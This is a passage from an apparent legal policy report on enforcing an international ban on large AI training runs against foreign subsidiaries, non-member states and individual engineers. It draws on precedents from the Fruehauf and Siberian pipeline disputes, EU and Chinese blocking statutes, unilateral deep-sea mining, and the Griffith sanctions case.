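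The parent told Fruehauf-France to cancel its contract with Berliet. Berliet refused to release the company and threatened to sue. Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of Fruehauf-France's exports, and the French commercial court expected damages of more than five million francs, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. If Fruehauf-France collapsed, more than 600 people would lose their jobs.

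The three French directors sued their American colleagues. The commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and perform the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 1965. The courts relied on *abus de droit*, or abuse of rights, a doctrine that lets French judges overturn a majority's decision if it harms the company's interests. Judges are usually reluctant to question business decisions, but they found that the majority had acted only to avoid personal liability under American law.

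The courts decided the case under French company law, so they did not have to rule on whether the United States had jurisdiction over Fruehauf-France. The Treasury then avoided a further confrontation by ruling that neither the parent nor its directors had controlled the company while the administrator was in charge. It therefore imposed no penalty, and China received its trucks.

A host state could treat an AI subsidiary in the same way. Suppose an American laboratory's French company had promised a customer a new model, and the laboratory cancelled the training run because of an American ban. A French court could appoint an administrator to finish the run. However, Fruehauf-France had its own factory, whereas an AI subsidiary might depend on code, model weights or passwords kept in California. If the laboratory withheld them, the administrator might be unable to complete the run. This is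 another reason to require parent companies to be able to cut off a subsidiary's access.

Courts still appoint administrators to take control of a subsidiary from its foreign parent. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia and put nearly all the voting rights held by its Chinese parent, Wingtech, under an independent administrator. The Dutch government had already intervened over an alleged transfer of production capacity abroad. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) recounts that China, the parent's home state, responded by stopping Nexperia's Chinese company from exporting certain finished parts, which alarmed European carmakers.

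### The Siberian pipeline

The largest conflict over American control of foreign companies began after Poland's military government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment. The main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The US government feared that its allies would come to depend on Soviet gas and that the Soviet Union would spend the revenue on Western technology. European governments wanted another source of gas because supplies from North Africa and the Middle East had been unreliable.

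In June 1982 Reagan extended the restrictions to American-owned companies abroad and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The rules also applied to contracts those companies had already signed. Dresser France was the only main pipeline contractor owned by an American company. The others, including Britain's John Brown and West Germany's AEG-Kanis, had used American designs or parts.

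Britain ordered four companies to make their deliveries under its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980. France used a law on requisitioning goods and services to have the contracts fulfilled. Italy and West Germany encouraged their companies to ignore the American rules. The US Commerce Department responded by suspending the export privileges of most of the companies involved, which cut off their supplies from the United States. Rizor reports that every company caught between the two sets of orders still chose to deliver.

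Reagan lifted the June sanctions on 13 November 1982, although the situation in Poland had not improved, and the Commerce Department restored the companies' export privileges. He announced an allied compromise on trade with the Soviet bloc, in which European governments agreed to consider stricter enforcement of their shared export controls. Rizor cites estimates that the June sanctions cost the United States $850 million, equivalent to 25,000 jobs, and that even full compliance would have delayed the pipeline by two years at most.

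A two-year delay would be worth much more under a training ban if safety researchers or treaty negotiators could use the time. But allied governments would have to accept that purpose. In 1982 they considered the American warnings about the pipeline and decided its benefits outweighed the risks.

### The Sensor judgment

Sensor Nederland was a Dutch company wholly owned by an American one. In 1982 it agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. After Reagan extended the embargo, Sensor told the buyer that, as a US corporation's subsidiary, it had to obey American law, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*. The buyer asked the District Court in The Hague to order delivery.

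The court decided *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982) on 17 September. Dutch law governed the contract, but a Dutch court could take account of a foreign law that had a sufficient connection with it. The court therefore asked whether international law allowed the United States to apply the embargo to Sensor, and considered three possible bases:

- Nationality: Sensor was a Dutch company under a 1956 treaty between the two countries, which assigned companies to the state under whose law they were formed. American ownership did not change that.
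- Protection of the state: the embargo served American foreign policy, which the court did not regard as the kind of security interest that this basis protects.
- Effects: the court could not see how a Dutch company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have a direct and unlawful effect inside the United States.

The court found that none of them justified the embargo's application to Sensor and ordered the company to deliver.

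The ruling on nationality would be a serious obstacle to a training ban that named foreign subsidiaries. A member state could more easily answer the rest of the judgment by arguing that an advanced model trained in Rotterdam might cause deaths in Chicago, whereas geophones in Siberia plainly would not. A Dutch judge might still think the danger too uncertain, particularly if the Dutch government had approved the training run.

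### Whether control is enough

A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can choose its directors, set its budget and move its staff. If the home state's law covered only companies registered there, a laboratory could escape a training ban by setting up a subsidiary abroad. The Restatement (Third) normally opposed regulating a foreign company on the basis of its ownership, but it accepted this argument in exceptional cases, where a rule was essential to a major national programme and would work only if it covered foreign subsidiaries. It also required a stronger justification for an order to the subsidiary than for one to the parent.

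A training ban would fit that exception better than the pipeline embargo did, because one unlicensed run could defeat the ban's purpose. But the Restatement (Third) also listed conflict with the host state's law or policy as a factor to weigh, and a host state that had licensed the training could point to a clear conflict.

The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), a formal protest over the pipeline sanctions, argued against using control of a company as a basis for jurisdiction over it. It relied on *Barcelona Traction* to argue that a company's nationality depends on its place of incorporation and registered office. It also argued that the United States was replacing European public policy with its own and enlisting European companies to carry it out. The Communities held that goods and technology have no nationality, so a European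 company did not become subject to American law by using an American licence or component.

The protest also pointed out that the United States objected when other states did the same. Congress had passed laws to stop American companies from joining foreign boycotts. The comparison is fair. If a Dutch company must answer to Washington because Americans control it, an American company under Chinese control must answer to Beijing, which few members of Congress would accept.

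Some of the Communities' arguments would be weaker against an AI ban. In their protest, they noted that the United States had based the embargo on its foreign-policy powers rather than its national-security powers, but Congress could expressly base a training ban on national security. It could also avoid the complaint about existing contracts by allowing time to end them, though a laboratory might use that time to finish a training run.

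Rizor suggests a compromise called the doctrine of evasion, which would protect the host state's sovereignty but let the home state close loopholes, as some countries' tax laws already do. Applied to AI, it would treat shell companies and established subsidiaries differently, much as the exception in *Barcelona Traction* would. That seems a better test than control alone, because the home state could still regulate the parents of established subsidiaries.

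### Europe's blocking statute

A blocking statute forbids people in one state to obey another state's extraterritorial rules. The EU adopted its version, Regulation 2271/96, in November 1996, mainly in response to new American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. After President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the EU extended the regulation to the restored American sanctions, as Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) explains. An annex to the regulation now lists the American rules on subsidiaries for both Cuba and Iran.

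Article 5 forbids EU companies to comply with the listed laws, whether directly or through a subsidiary. This applies to a company incorporated in the EU even if its parent is American. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and companies can sue for damages if those laws cause them losses. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if disobeying the American law would seriously damage its interests or those of the EU.

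The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 5 in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, had a branch in Hamburg that bought telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. In November 2018, soon after the United States put the bank on its sanctions list, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the contracts. Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, made about half its turnover in the United States.

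The court held that Article 5 applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. A company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another reason. A court that finds a breach can treat the cancellation as void unless the consequences for the company would be disproportionate. In judging proportionality, it must consider the losses the company might suffer and whether the company asked the Commission for permission.

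This judgment makes it harder for a company to defend itself by staying silent, but it also lets a company with a large American business argue that it cannot afford to obey European law. A laboratory's Irish subsidiary would have to make similar arguments if the EU added an American training ban to the annex. Unless the EU did so, the regulation would not stop the subsidiary from following the ban.

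Governments can also settle these conflicts themselves. In 2007, the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers before an American investment fund bought it. Austria began proceedings against the bank, then dropped them after the US Treasury licensed the bank to keep the customers. This solution would rarely be available under an AI ban, because a member state is unlikely to license frontier training to please an ally.

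### China's blocking rules

In January 2021, China's commerce ministry adopted blocking rules that let it prohibit compliance with a foreign measure. That June, the legislature passed an anti-foreign-sanctions law that lets the government retaliate against foreigners and lets Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures".

China's commerce ministry issued no prohibition order for five years. On 28 April 2026, OFAC warned that banks could face sanctions for helping five Chinese refineries trade in Iranian oil, according to CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026). Four days later, the ministry forbade compliance with the US sanctions on those refineries. The order binds Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies and foreign nationals in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions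 and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Those bound by the order may apply for an exemption, and violators can face warnings, fines and orders to correct their conduct.

On 13 April China had also issued a broader regulation against improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, Order 835. The justice ministry first used it on 15 May, to prohibit cooperation with an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. That investigation was not a sanction, so China may block other kinds of foreign regulation too. The possible penalties include restrictions on leaving China, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). An American manager in Shanghai who told staff to comply with a US training ban might therefore be prevented from leaving the country.

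Chinese companies have also begun to bring private claims. Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sent about $40 million through two American banks in 2023 to buy oil. The banks never completed the payments and later told Haiyue they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC. In early 2026, Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries, and courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases. In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its executives in China for about $1.2 billion, according to Morrison Foerster. If a laboratory cancelled a Chinese customer's training run because of an American ban, its Chinese subsidiary could face the same kind of claim.

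China has already applied this language to AI. In October 2026, the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the American steps "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A ban that treated every unlicensed laboratory alike would be harder to call discriminatory than one aimed at Chinese companies, but China could still use Order 835 to object to the ban's application abroad.

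### Two commands at once

A company prosecuted in the United States can argue that a foreign government forced it to break American law. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), a federal court in Delaware accepted this defence from oil companies that had refused to sell Venezuelan crude to an American refiner because Venezuela had forbidden the sales. Under the Restatement (Fourth), a court may accept the defence at its discretion, but only if the company faces severe penalties under the foreign law and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

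In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust case against London reinsurers to proceed. British law permitted their conduct but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both countries' laws by refraining. A laboratory with a training permit from a non-member state would lose on the same reasoning, because it could comply with both states' laws by leaving the permit unused.

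A blocking statute may not amount to compulsion either. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), prosecutors charged an American company and its managers over sales to Cuba. The defendants argued that Canadian, British and European blocking laws compelled the sales. The court rejected the argument because those laws did not require anyone to sell to Cuba. They prohibited refusing to sell because of the American embargo, and a company could still refuse for other reasons. An AI subsidiary could likewise decline a training run because it cost too much, although after *Bank Melli* a European court might ask it to prove that this was the reason.

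A direct order is different. In 2021 the Second Circuit dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C makers because it found that Chinese law had required them to fix prices. A judge might give less weight to foreign law in a criminal case about national security than in a civil case about trade. But a subsidiary under a court-appointed administrator, like Fruehauf-France, could seriously argue that it had no choice. A laboratory that had asked the host government for the order could not seriously argue this, because it would have created the conflict itself.

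### Why companies usually obey Washington

The penalties for violating US sanctions are usually much larger than those for breaking a blocking statute. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for violating them. EU governments set their own penalties under the EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, and have rarely imposed any.

The French oil company Total withdrew from a large Iranian gas project in 2018, despite the EU's blocking statute. It said that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing and that Americans held more than 30 per cent of its shares. An AI laboratory would have similar reasons to obey a US ban, since it would probably need American investors, cloud services or chips, and its senior staff would want to be able to travel to the United States.

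The companies in the pipeline dispute made the opposite choice in 1982. Their governments ordered or encouraged them to deliver, they risked losing contracts they had already signed, and the United States threatened to cut off their access to American exports but not to banks. American sanctions can now cut off both. According to Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026), the sanctions on the five Chinese refineries effectively cut them off from the dollar system and put their foreign partners at risk.

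But companies that need the United States less can resist more easily. Fortune (2026) reports that China's independent refineries typically depend less on American finance than its large state refiners do, and that banks can use yuan payments that are harder for American authorities to see. A foreign AI laboratory with government funding, local staff and enough chips for its next training run would be in a similar position, and might give up the American market rather than abandon its model.

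## Deep-sea mining licences outside the international regime

The International Seabed Authority claims the sole right to license mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The United States, which tried to extend its own rules into other countries in the sanctions disputes, never joined the Authority and is considering applications to mine there under its own law. The leading applicant is a subsidiary of a company from Canada, which is a member. An AI treaty with one licensed developer would face much the same problem if a laboratory from a member state got a training permit from a powerful non-member.

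### One licensing body

The companies want polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the Pacific floor that are rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and makes its resources the common heritage of humankind. Under Article 137, no state, company or person may appropriate any part of the Area or acquire rights in its minerals except through the convention's system. Members may not recognise claims made outside it.

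The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, runs the international deep-sea mining regime for more than 170 members. A private company that wants to explore needs a contract with the Authority and a member state to sponsor it. Even then, it gets no independent title to the minerals. In *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described a contractor's rights as "derivative of, and inseparable from" the framework of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

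The convention also provides for a company, the Enterprise, to mine on behalf of the international community. The Enterprise resembles the proposed AI developer but would have no monopoly. The Authority reserves areas of seabed for the Enterprise, which has never mined anything. The Enterprise has an interim director-general and a budget of $794,500 for 2027 and 2028, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

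### What a sponsoring state must do

Sponsorship makes a government responsible for each private contractor. In 2010 the Authority's Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber what a sponsor's obligations were and when it would be liable for damage, as Anton, Makgill and Payne explain in *Seabed Mining*. Nauru (now called Naoero), a Pacific state with about 12,000 people, prompted the request because it was sponsoring Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and feared being liable for more than it could pay.

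ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011) requires a sponsoring state to exercise due diligence over its contractor, but not to guarantee that the contractor will obey the rules. The state must pass suitable laws, enforce them and supervise the contractor. Riskier activities call for more diligence, and a private agreement with the contractor is not enough. The state is liable only if its own failure to meet these duties caused the damage. The Chamber held rich and poor states to the same general standard because companies might otherwise set up in lenient countries, which it called sponsoring states "of convenience".

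If this standard applied to the duty in MIRI's draft AI treaty not to "permit" large training runs, a member would breach that duty by passing a ban and never enforcing it, but not if one engineer evaded serious enforcement.

However, the Council had asked only about sponsors, and a company that mines outside the system may not have one. Article 139 of the convention appears to cover that case. It requires members to ensure that their nationals, and any companies that the members or their nationals "effectively control", follow the convention when mining the seabed. Under a literal reading, Canada has a duty regarding both a Canadian company and its American subsidiary. Canada could reply that the drafters had sponsored contractors in mind, and the 2011 opinion does not settle the point.

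The convention does not define effective control either. Control could be economic, depending on who owns and directs the company, or regulatory, depending on which state incorporated and supervises it. Nauru can sponsor a Canadian-owned company by itself under the regulatory view, but the economic view would make Canada a sponsor too. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates made some progress in July 2026 by treating control as a question of fact, but they have not agreed on a definition. The negotiators of an AI treaty should define effective control before they open the treaty for signature, because by then some members will have laboratories to protect.

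### The American law of 1980

The U.S. Congress passed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* in 1980, during negotiations on the convention. Congress intended the Act as an interim measure until an international regime was in place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). But the Reagan administration refused to sign the convention in 1982, largely because of its seabed rules. A 1994 agreement changed many of those rules, but the Senate has never approved either treaty, and the interim Act remains in place after 46 years.

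Section 101 forbids any "United States citizen" to explore for or recover deep-sea minerals without an American licence or permit, a licence from a "reciprocating state", or authorisation under an international agreement in force for the United States. An AI ban could use almost the same wording. The section covers only conduct outside American territory, so the presumption against extraterritoriality is no obstacle, and the exception for international agreements leaves room for a treaty that the country might join later.

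The Act defines a United States citizen to include individual Americans, companies organised under American law, and foreign companies in which either holds the controlling interest. An American can hold that interest through shareholdings, common directors or contracts that "substantially affect the independent business behavior" of the company. As in Hawley's bill, a stake of less than half might therefore be enough. The definition has not caused a dispute on the scale of the one over the Siberian pipeline, partly because commercial mining has not begun and companies have had little reason to test it.

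The definition does not exclude American companies with foreign owners, so a Canadian company can become eligible for an American permit by setting up a subsidiary in the United States. Conversely, for ten years until 2023, the American company Lockheed Martin owned a British subsidiary that held exploration contracts with the Authority under British sponsorship.

The Act may also discourage Americans from working within the international system. It exempts people who supply equipment or services to a mine only if the mine has one of the authorisations listed in section 101. The convention is not in force for the United States, so an American who equipped a mine licensed only by the Authority could not use the exemption. A non-member state could similarly forbid its engineers to work for the international AI developer.

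The United States does not claim to own the seabed. An American licence is exclusive only against other United States citizens and the nationals of reciprocating states. It would not give the holder a right to exclude a Chinese ship. If such a ship interfered, the Secretary of State would have to seek a solution by "all peaceful means".

A reciprocating state recognises American licences and regulates its own miners in a compatible way. In 1984 the United States agreed with Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany to avoid overlapping claims. The other seven joined the convention in the 1990s, after the 1994 agreement ended compulsory technology transfers and required the Enterprise to operate on commercial terms. States that rejected a single AI developer might form a similar group, and winning them back could require weakening the developer.

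### The Metals Company

The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm listed on Nasdaq, owns NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. Both subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority, but neither can mine commercially until the Authority adopts rules for it. The Authority has worked on those rules since 2014 and has regularly missed its deadlines, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

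In March 2025 TMC announced that another subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply for permission under the 1980 Act. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, warned that unilateral mining would violate international law. On 24 April President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which directed federal agencies to facilitate deep-sea mining, including in international waters (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026). Within days TMC USA submitted applications to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) covering many of the areas in TMC's existing contracts with the Authority. Applications outside the international system now also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise.

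The Authority has no power over NOAA and no contract with TMC USA, but it has contracts with the sister companies. In July 2025 its Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaching their obligations, including through "direct or indirect actions" outside the multilateral framework. In January 2026 the secretary-general wrote to all 21 contractors, and every one reported that nothing had put it at risk of a breach. An expert commission then sent further questions to two of them. It asked NORI whether it had done anything that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside the convention, and whether it had shared its exploration data.

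A mining application depends on survey data. At the Authority's July meeting, Greenpeace argued that TMC USA's plans drew on information that NORI and TOML had collected under their international contracts. An AI laboratory could similarly develop a training method under a member state's research permit and then pass it to an affiliate in a non-member state.

NORI and TOML sued the Authority in June 2026, arguing that it had not explained the basis of the inquiry or given them a fair chance to respond. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its procedures and questions, but did not stop the inquiry. Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract, due to expire on 22 July, by five years. Several members stressed that the extension was not a judgment on NORI's compliance. The Council gave the commission until the end of its session in mid-2027 to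 provide the explanations.

TMC can therefore pursue both routes at once, with one subsidiary under contract to the Authority and another applying to the United States. An AI treaty could prevent a similar arrangement by making every permit conditional on the conduct of the whole corporate group. A laboratory would then lose its research permits at home if an affiliate abroad did unlicensed frontier training.

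The American process has moved faster. By September NOAA had certified TMC USA's exploration application, a step that comes before a licence. On 30 September two conservation groups sued, alleging that the agency had withheld documents the public should have seen, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November TMC said it expected decisions on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 per cent that morning, Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other companies have applied after TMC, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which said in June that its application had passed NOAA's "substantial compliance" review, according to Schuler's *NOAA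 Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

### Whether the monopoly binds a non-member

The United States has not accepted the convention, so the Authority's monopoly binds it only if the rule against appropriating the seabed has become customary law. American conduct provides evidence both for and against this. The United States voted for a 1970 UN resolution that declared the seabed's minerals the common heritage of mankind. But in the 1980 Act, Congress recorded the American opinion that mining is a freedom of the high seas, and it has never withdrawn that opinion.

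The Authority's members could ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion. In July 2026 they discussed draft questions on whether the rule is customary international law and what their duty not to recognise claims made outside the regime requires. Russia supported the request and China supported it in principle. Many others wanted more time to refine the questions, and the members deferred the matter to 2027.

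Even without the monopoly, the United States may have environmental duties. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary international law requires it to prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess the environmental effects before anyone mines. Members of an AI treaty could use this part of the precedent to argue that a host state, whether or not it has signed, has a customary duty to prevent work on its territory from seriously harming other countries. They would still struggle to show that a training run breaches this duty before anyone has used the model.

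### Members and their own nationals

TMC's American project depends on companies and governments inside the international system. Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor, has agreed to provide TMC USA with technology and infrastructure, according to Greenpeace International. Korea Zinc, a South Korean metals company, announced an investment of about $85 million in TMC in June 2025, less than two months after the American application. Nauru revised its sponsorship agreement in May 2025, and NORI will pay Nauru if TMC USA mines under an American permit. Nauru is a member of the Authority, and so are Canada, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Korea. Those four countries could regulate TMC, Allseas and Korea Zinc on the basis of nationality if they chose to.

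Members have together ordered the inquiry and reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive mandate, and 46 countries have called for a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. Their use of national law against their own companies is much less visible. In July 2026 Greenpeace International was still urging governments to act against "any company or national connected to unilateral mining". At the Authority's meeting that month, the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, warned members not to use the proposed advisory opinion as a reason to postpone national measures. Governments may have pressed companies in private, but TMC had not withdrawn the application.

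Governments have some legitimate reasons to wait. NOAA had not approved any application by July, and a state could punish preparations only if it had a law that covered them. Some members have laws on deep-sea mining, such as China's 2016 statute, which requires Chinese citizens and companies to get a permit. Many others have no such law.

In its 2011 opinion, the Chamber counted collecting minerals and lifting them to the surface as "activities in the Area", but not processing them on land. Article 139 of the convention would therefore apply more clearly to a contractor operating the mining equipment than to an investor or a refinery. A refinery that bought the nodules could still fall under Article 137, which separately bars acquiring minerals outside the system. An AI treaty would avoid most of this uncertainty if it banned helping "anyone" do what it prohibits, as the Chemical Weapons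 Convention does.

This record is discouraging for a treaty that leaves each member to decide when to act against its own companies. Governments have publicly defended the Authority's monopoly while companies based in their countries helped to prepare a project that would break it. They might act more firmly over AI if they believed a dangerous model could harm their own citizens, whereas few Canadian or Dutch voters expect a mine on the Pacific floor to harm them. But a state that let its companies take part in unlicensed AI training would also gain more financially than it would from seabed mining.

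### A mine at sea and a data centre on land

Nationality jurisdiction should be easier to use over seabed mining than over a foreign data centre. The Area lies outside every state's territory, so Canada could forbid a Canadian company to mine there without overriding a host state's policy. If the company were running a data centre abroad, the host state's police could protect the site and its courts could order the company to finish a training run. The members' caution over mining therefore cannot be due to a host state's territorial rights. An AI ban would have to overcome those rights as well as the political difficulty of opposing a powerful non-member.

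The United States can use ships as a partial substitute for territory. On the high seas, a ship is mainly subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies. The 1980 Act requires any ship that recovers minerals under an American permit to be on the US register, so a contractor would have to register even a European-owned ship there, which would put it under American law. The ship's former flag state could no longer control it on the basis of its flag, though the owner's home state could still regulate the owner.

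Mining is also slow and hard to hide, because a ship must return to the same site for years and bring its cargo ashore. The Authority's Council ordered its inquiry about four months after TMC's announcement, and the secretary-general wrote to contractors nearly six months later. TMC still had no permit by then, so the delay did little immediate damage, but an AI laboratory could have finished a four-month training run before the inquiry began.

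The rule against recognising claims made outside the regime would also be less effective for AI. A company that buys nickel wants to be sure that it owns the metal, and a member state's court could refuse to accept a title based on an American permit. The 1980 Act weakens this threat by normally requiring companies to process the minerals in the United States, where courts would accept the title. The threat would matter little to an AI developer, because it can keep its model secret and sell access over the internet rather than the model itself.

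Members could refuse to enforce the developer's contracts and forbid their own companies to pay for its services. They should be careful about denying the model trade secret protection, which would punish the developer but also make it easier for others to copy a model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

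## Virgil Griffith and Daniel Duggan: individuals pursued for expertise given abroad

An engineer can take valuable knowledge abroad without carrying anything. The United States has pursued two men for sharing expertise in other countries. Virgil Griffith, an American who advised North Koreans on cryptocurrency, pleaded guilty. Daniel Duggan, a former American whom prosecutors accuse of training Chinese military pilots, denies the charges and has not stood trial.

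### A conference in Pyongyang

Griffith lived in Singapore and worked for the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In 2018 he texted a colleague that setting up part of the network in North Korea would help the country get round sanctions. The State Department refused him permission to travel to a cryptocurrency conference there. He went anyway, on a visa he had requested from North Korea's UN mission in New York, and spoke to about 100 people in Pyongyang in April 2019.

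An executive order of March 2016 forbids a United States person, "wherever located", to export services to North Korea without a licence. The order therefore applied to Griffith even though he lived in Singapore. Living there made him harder to arrest, but he reported the trip to the US embassy himself, and over the next seven months he met FBI agents in New York and San Francisco and handed over his phone. Officers arrested him at Los Angeles airport in November 2019.

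Prosecutors charged Griffith with a single count of conspiring to violate the sanctions. They alleged an agreement to provide services that lasted from August 2018 to November 2019, so their case did not depend on the talk alone. A training ban with a conspiracy offence could similarly apply to an engineer who agreed to join an unlicensed run, even before the run crossed the threshold.

Griffith pleaded guilty in September 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced*, he tried to recruit other Americans and pursued plans to exchange cryptocurrency between North and South Korea. He faced up to 20 years in prison, CoinDesk's *Former Ethereum Developer Virgil Griffith Sentenced to 5+ Years in Prison* (2022) reported. In April 2022 the judge sentenced him to 63 months and fined him $100,000, then reduced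 the term to 56 months in 2024. Van Voris (2022) reported that Griffith told the court he had "arrogantly and erroneously" believed he knew better than the authorities and the colleagues and relatives who had tried to dissuade him.

The Department of Justice thanked the Singapore police for their help with the investigation. Singapore has its own duty to enforce the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea. A state outside an AI agreement would have no such duty and might employ the engineer.

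### Whether advice is protected speech

Before the plea, Griffith's lawyers argued that he had given an unpaid talk about things anyone could find on Google, and that the prosecution punished "pure speech". The government replied that North Korean officials had approved his topics, and that he had drawn diagrams on a whiteboard and answered the audience's questions. Just Security's *Recent North Korea Sanctions Arrest Raises Questions About Free Speech Rights* warned that the Department of Justice might be using emergency sanctions powers to encroach on the First Amendment.

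In *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith*, the trial judge, Castel (2021), refused to dismiss the case. He held that unpaid work can count as a service. He also provisionally accepted the Treasury's narrow reading that the exemption for "informational materials" covers only material that already exists in finished form. On that reading, an American may send a published article to North Korea but may not write one to order or adapt it to the reader's needs. Castel reached this conclusion partly by deferring to the Treasury. The Supreme Court has since told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, so the Treasury's reading is less secure than it was in 2021.

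On the constitutional question, Castel assumed that the strictest test applied, which required the government to have a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. He accepted national security as the compelling interest and found the rule narrow because it concerned one country, exempted existing information, allowed people to apply for a licence and punished only wilful violations. The ruling followed *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to give training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups.

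An AI ban would meet some of those conditions less easily. It would apply in every non-member state, and under a single-developer treaty the engineer could not get a licence. But operating a training run is less obviously speech than giving a talk, and a FLOP threshold would define the forbidden activity precisely. Prosecutors would have a strong case against an engineer who managed the run and a much weaker one against a professor who explained the methods at a public lecture. A consultant who spent a week advising the foreign team would fall in between. Castel held in the alternative that speech gets less protection when it is only a subordinate part of a service, which would help the prosecution.

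Courts have been less willing to uphold bans on services where the security interest was weaker. In January 2021 another judge in New York, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled for law professors and others who challenged penalties for assisting people at the International Criminal Court (ICC). Castel distinguished that ruling because the ban covered even ICC investigations that the United States supported, whereas any service to North Korea was arguably harmful. After President Trump issued a similar order in 2025, Furman (2025) also ruled for the challengers in *Rona v. Trump*.

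In another challenge to the ICC sanctions, the U.S. government cited the exemption for informational materials as a reason to doubt that the ban restricted the plaintiffs' work at all (*Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The government could not make that argument about an AI statute without such an exemption.

### What Spain and Saudi Arabia did

American prosecutors also charged Alejandro Cao de Benós, a Spaniard who has long represented North Korea abroad, and Christopher Emms, a British cryptocurrency specialist. They accuse both men of organising the conference with Griffith's help. Neither was a U.S. person, so the case against them rests largely on the allegation that they conspired with Griffith, who was one.

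Spanish police arrested Cao de Benós in Madrid in early December 2023, according to Catalan News' *Catalan on FBI most wanted list over North Korea links arrested* (2023). A judge soon released him at the prosecutors' request and ordered the withdrawal of his passport, which another court already held. CriptoNoticias reports that the prosecutors cited his Spanish nationality and doubted that Spanish or European law contained a matching crime. The United States still had to submit a formal extradition request, according to Coinlive. Spain, like every other UN member, must apply the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, so countries that share a policy may not all treat the same conduct as a crime.

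Spain had refused an American request a few months earlier. US prosecutors wanted Richard Masters, a British businessman in Mallorca, over the management of a yacht belonging to the sanctioned Russian oligarch Viktor Vekselberg. The Majorca Daily Bulletin (2023) reported that Spain's National Court found that maintaining the yacht was not a crime under Spanish law.

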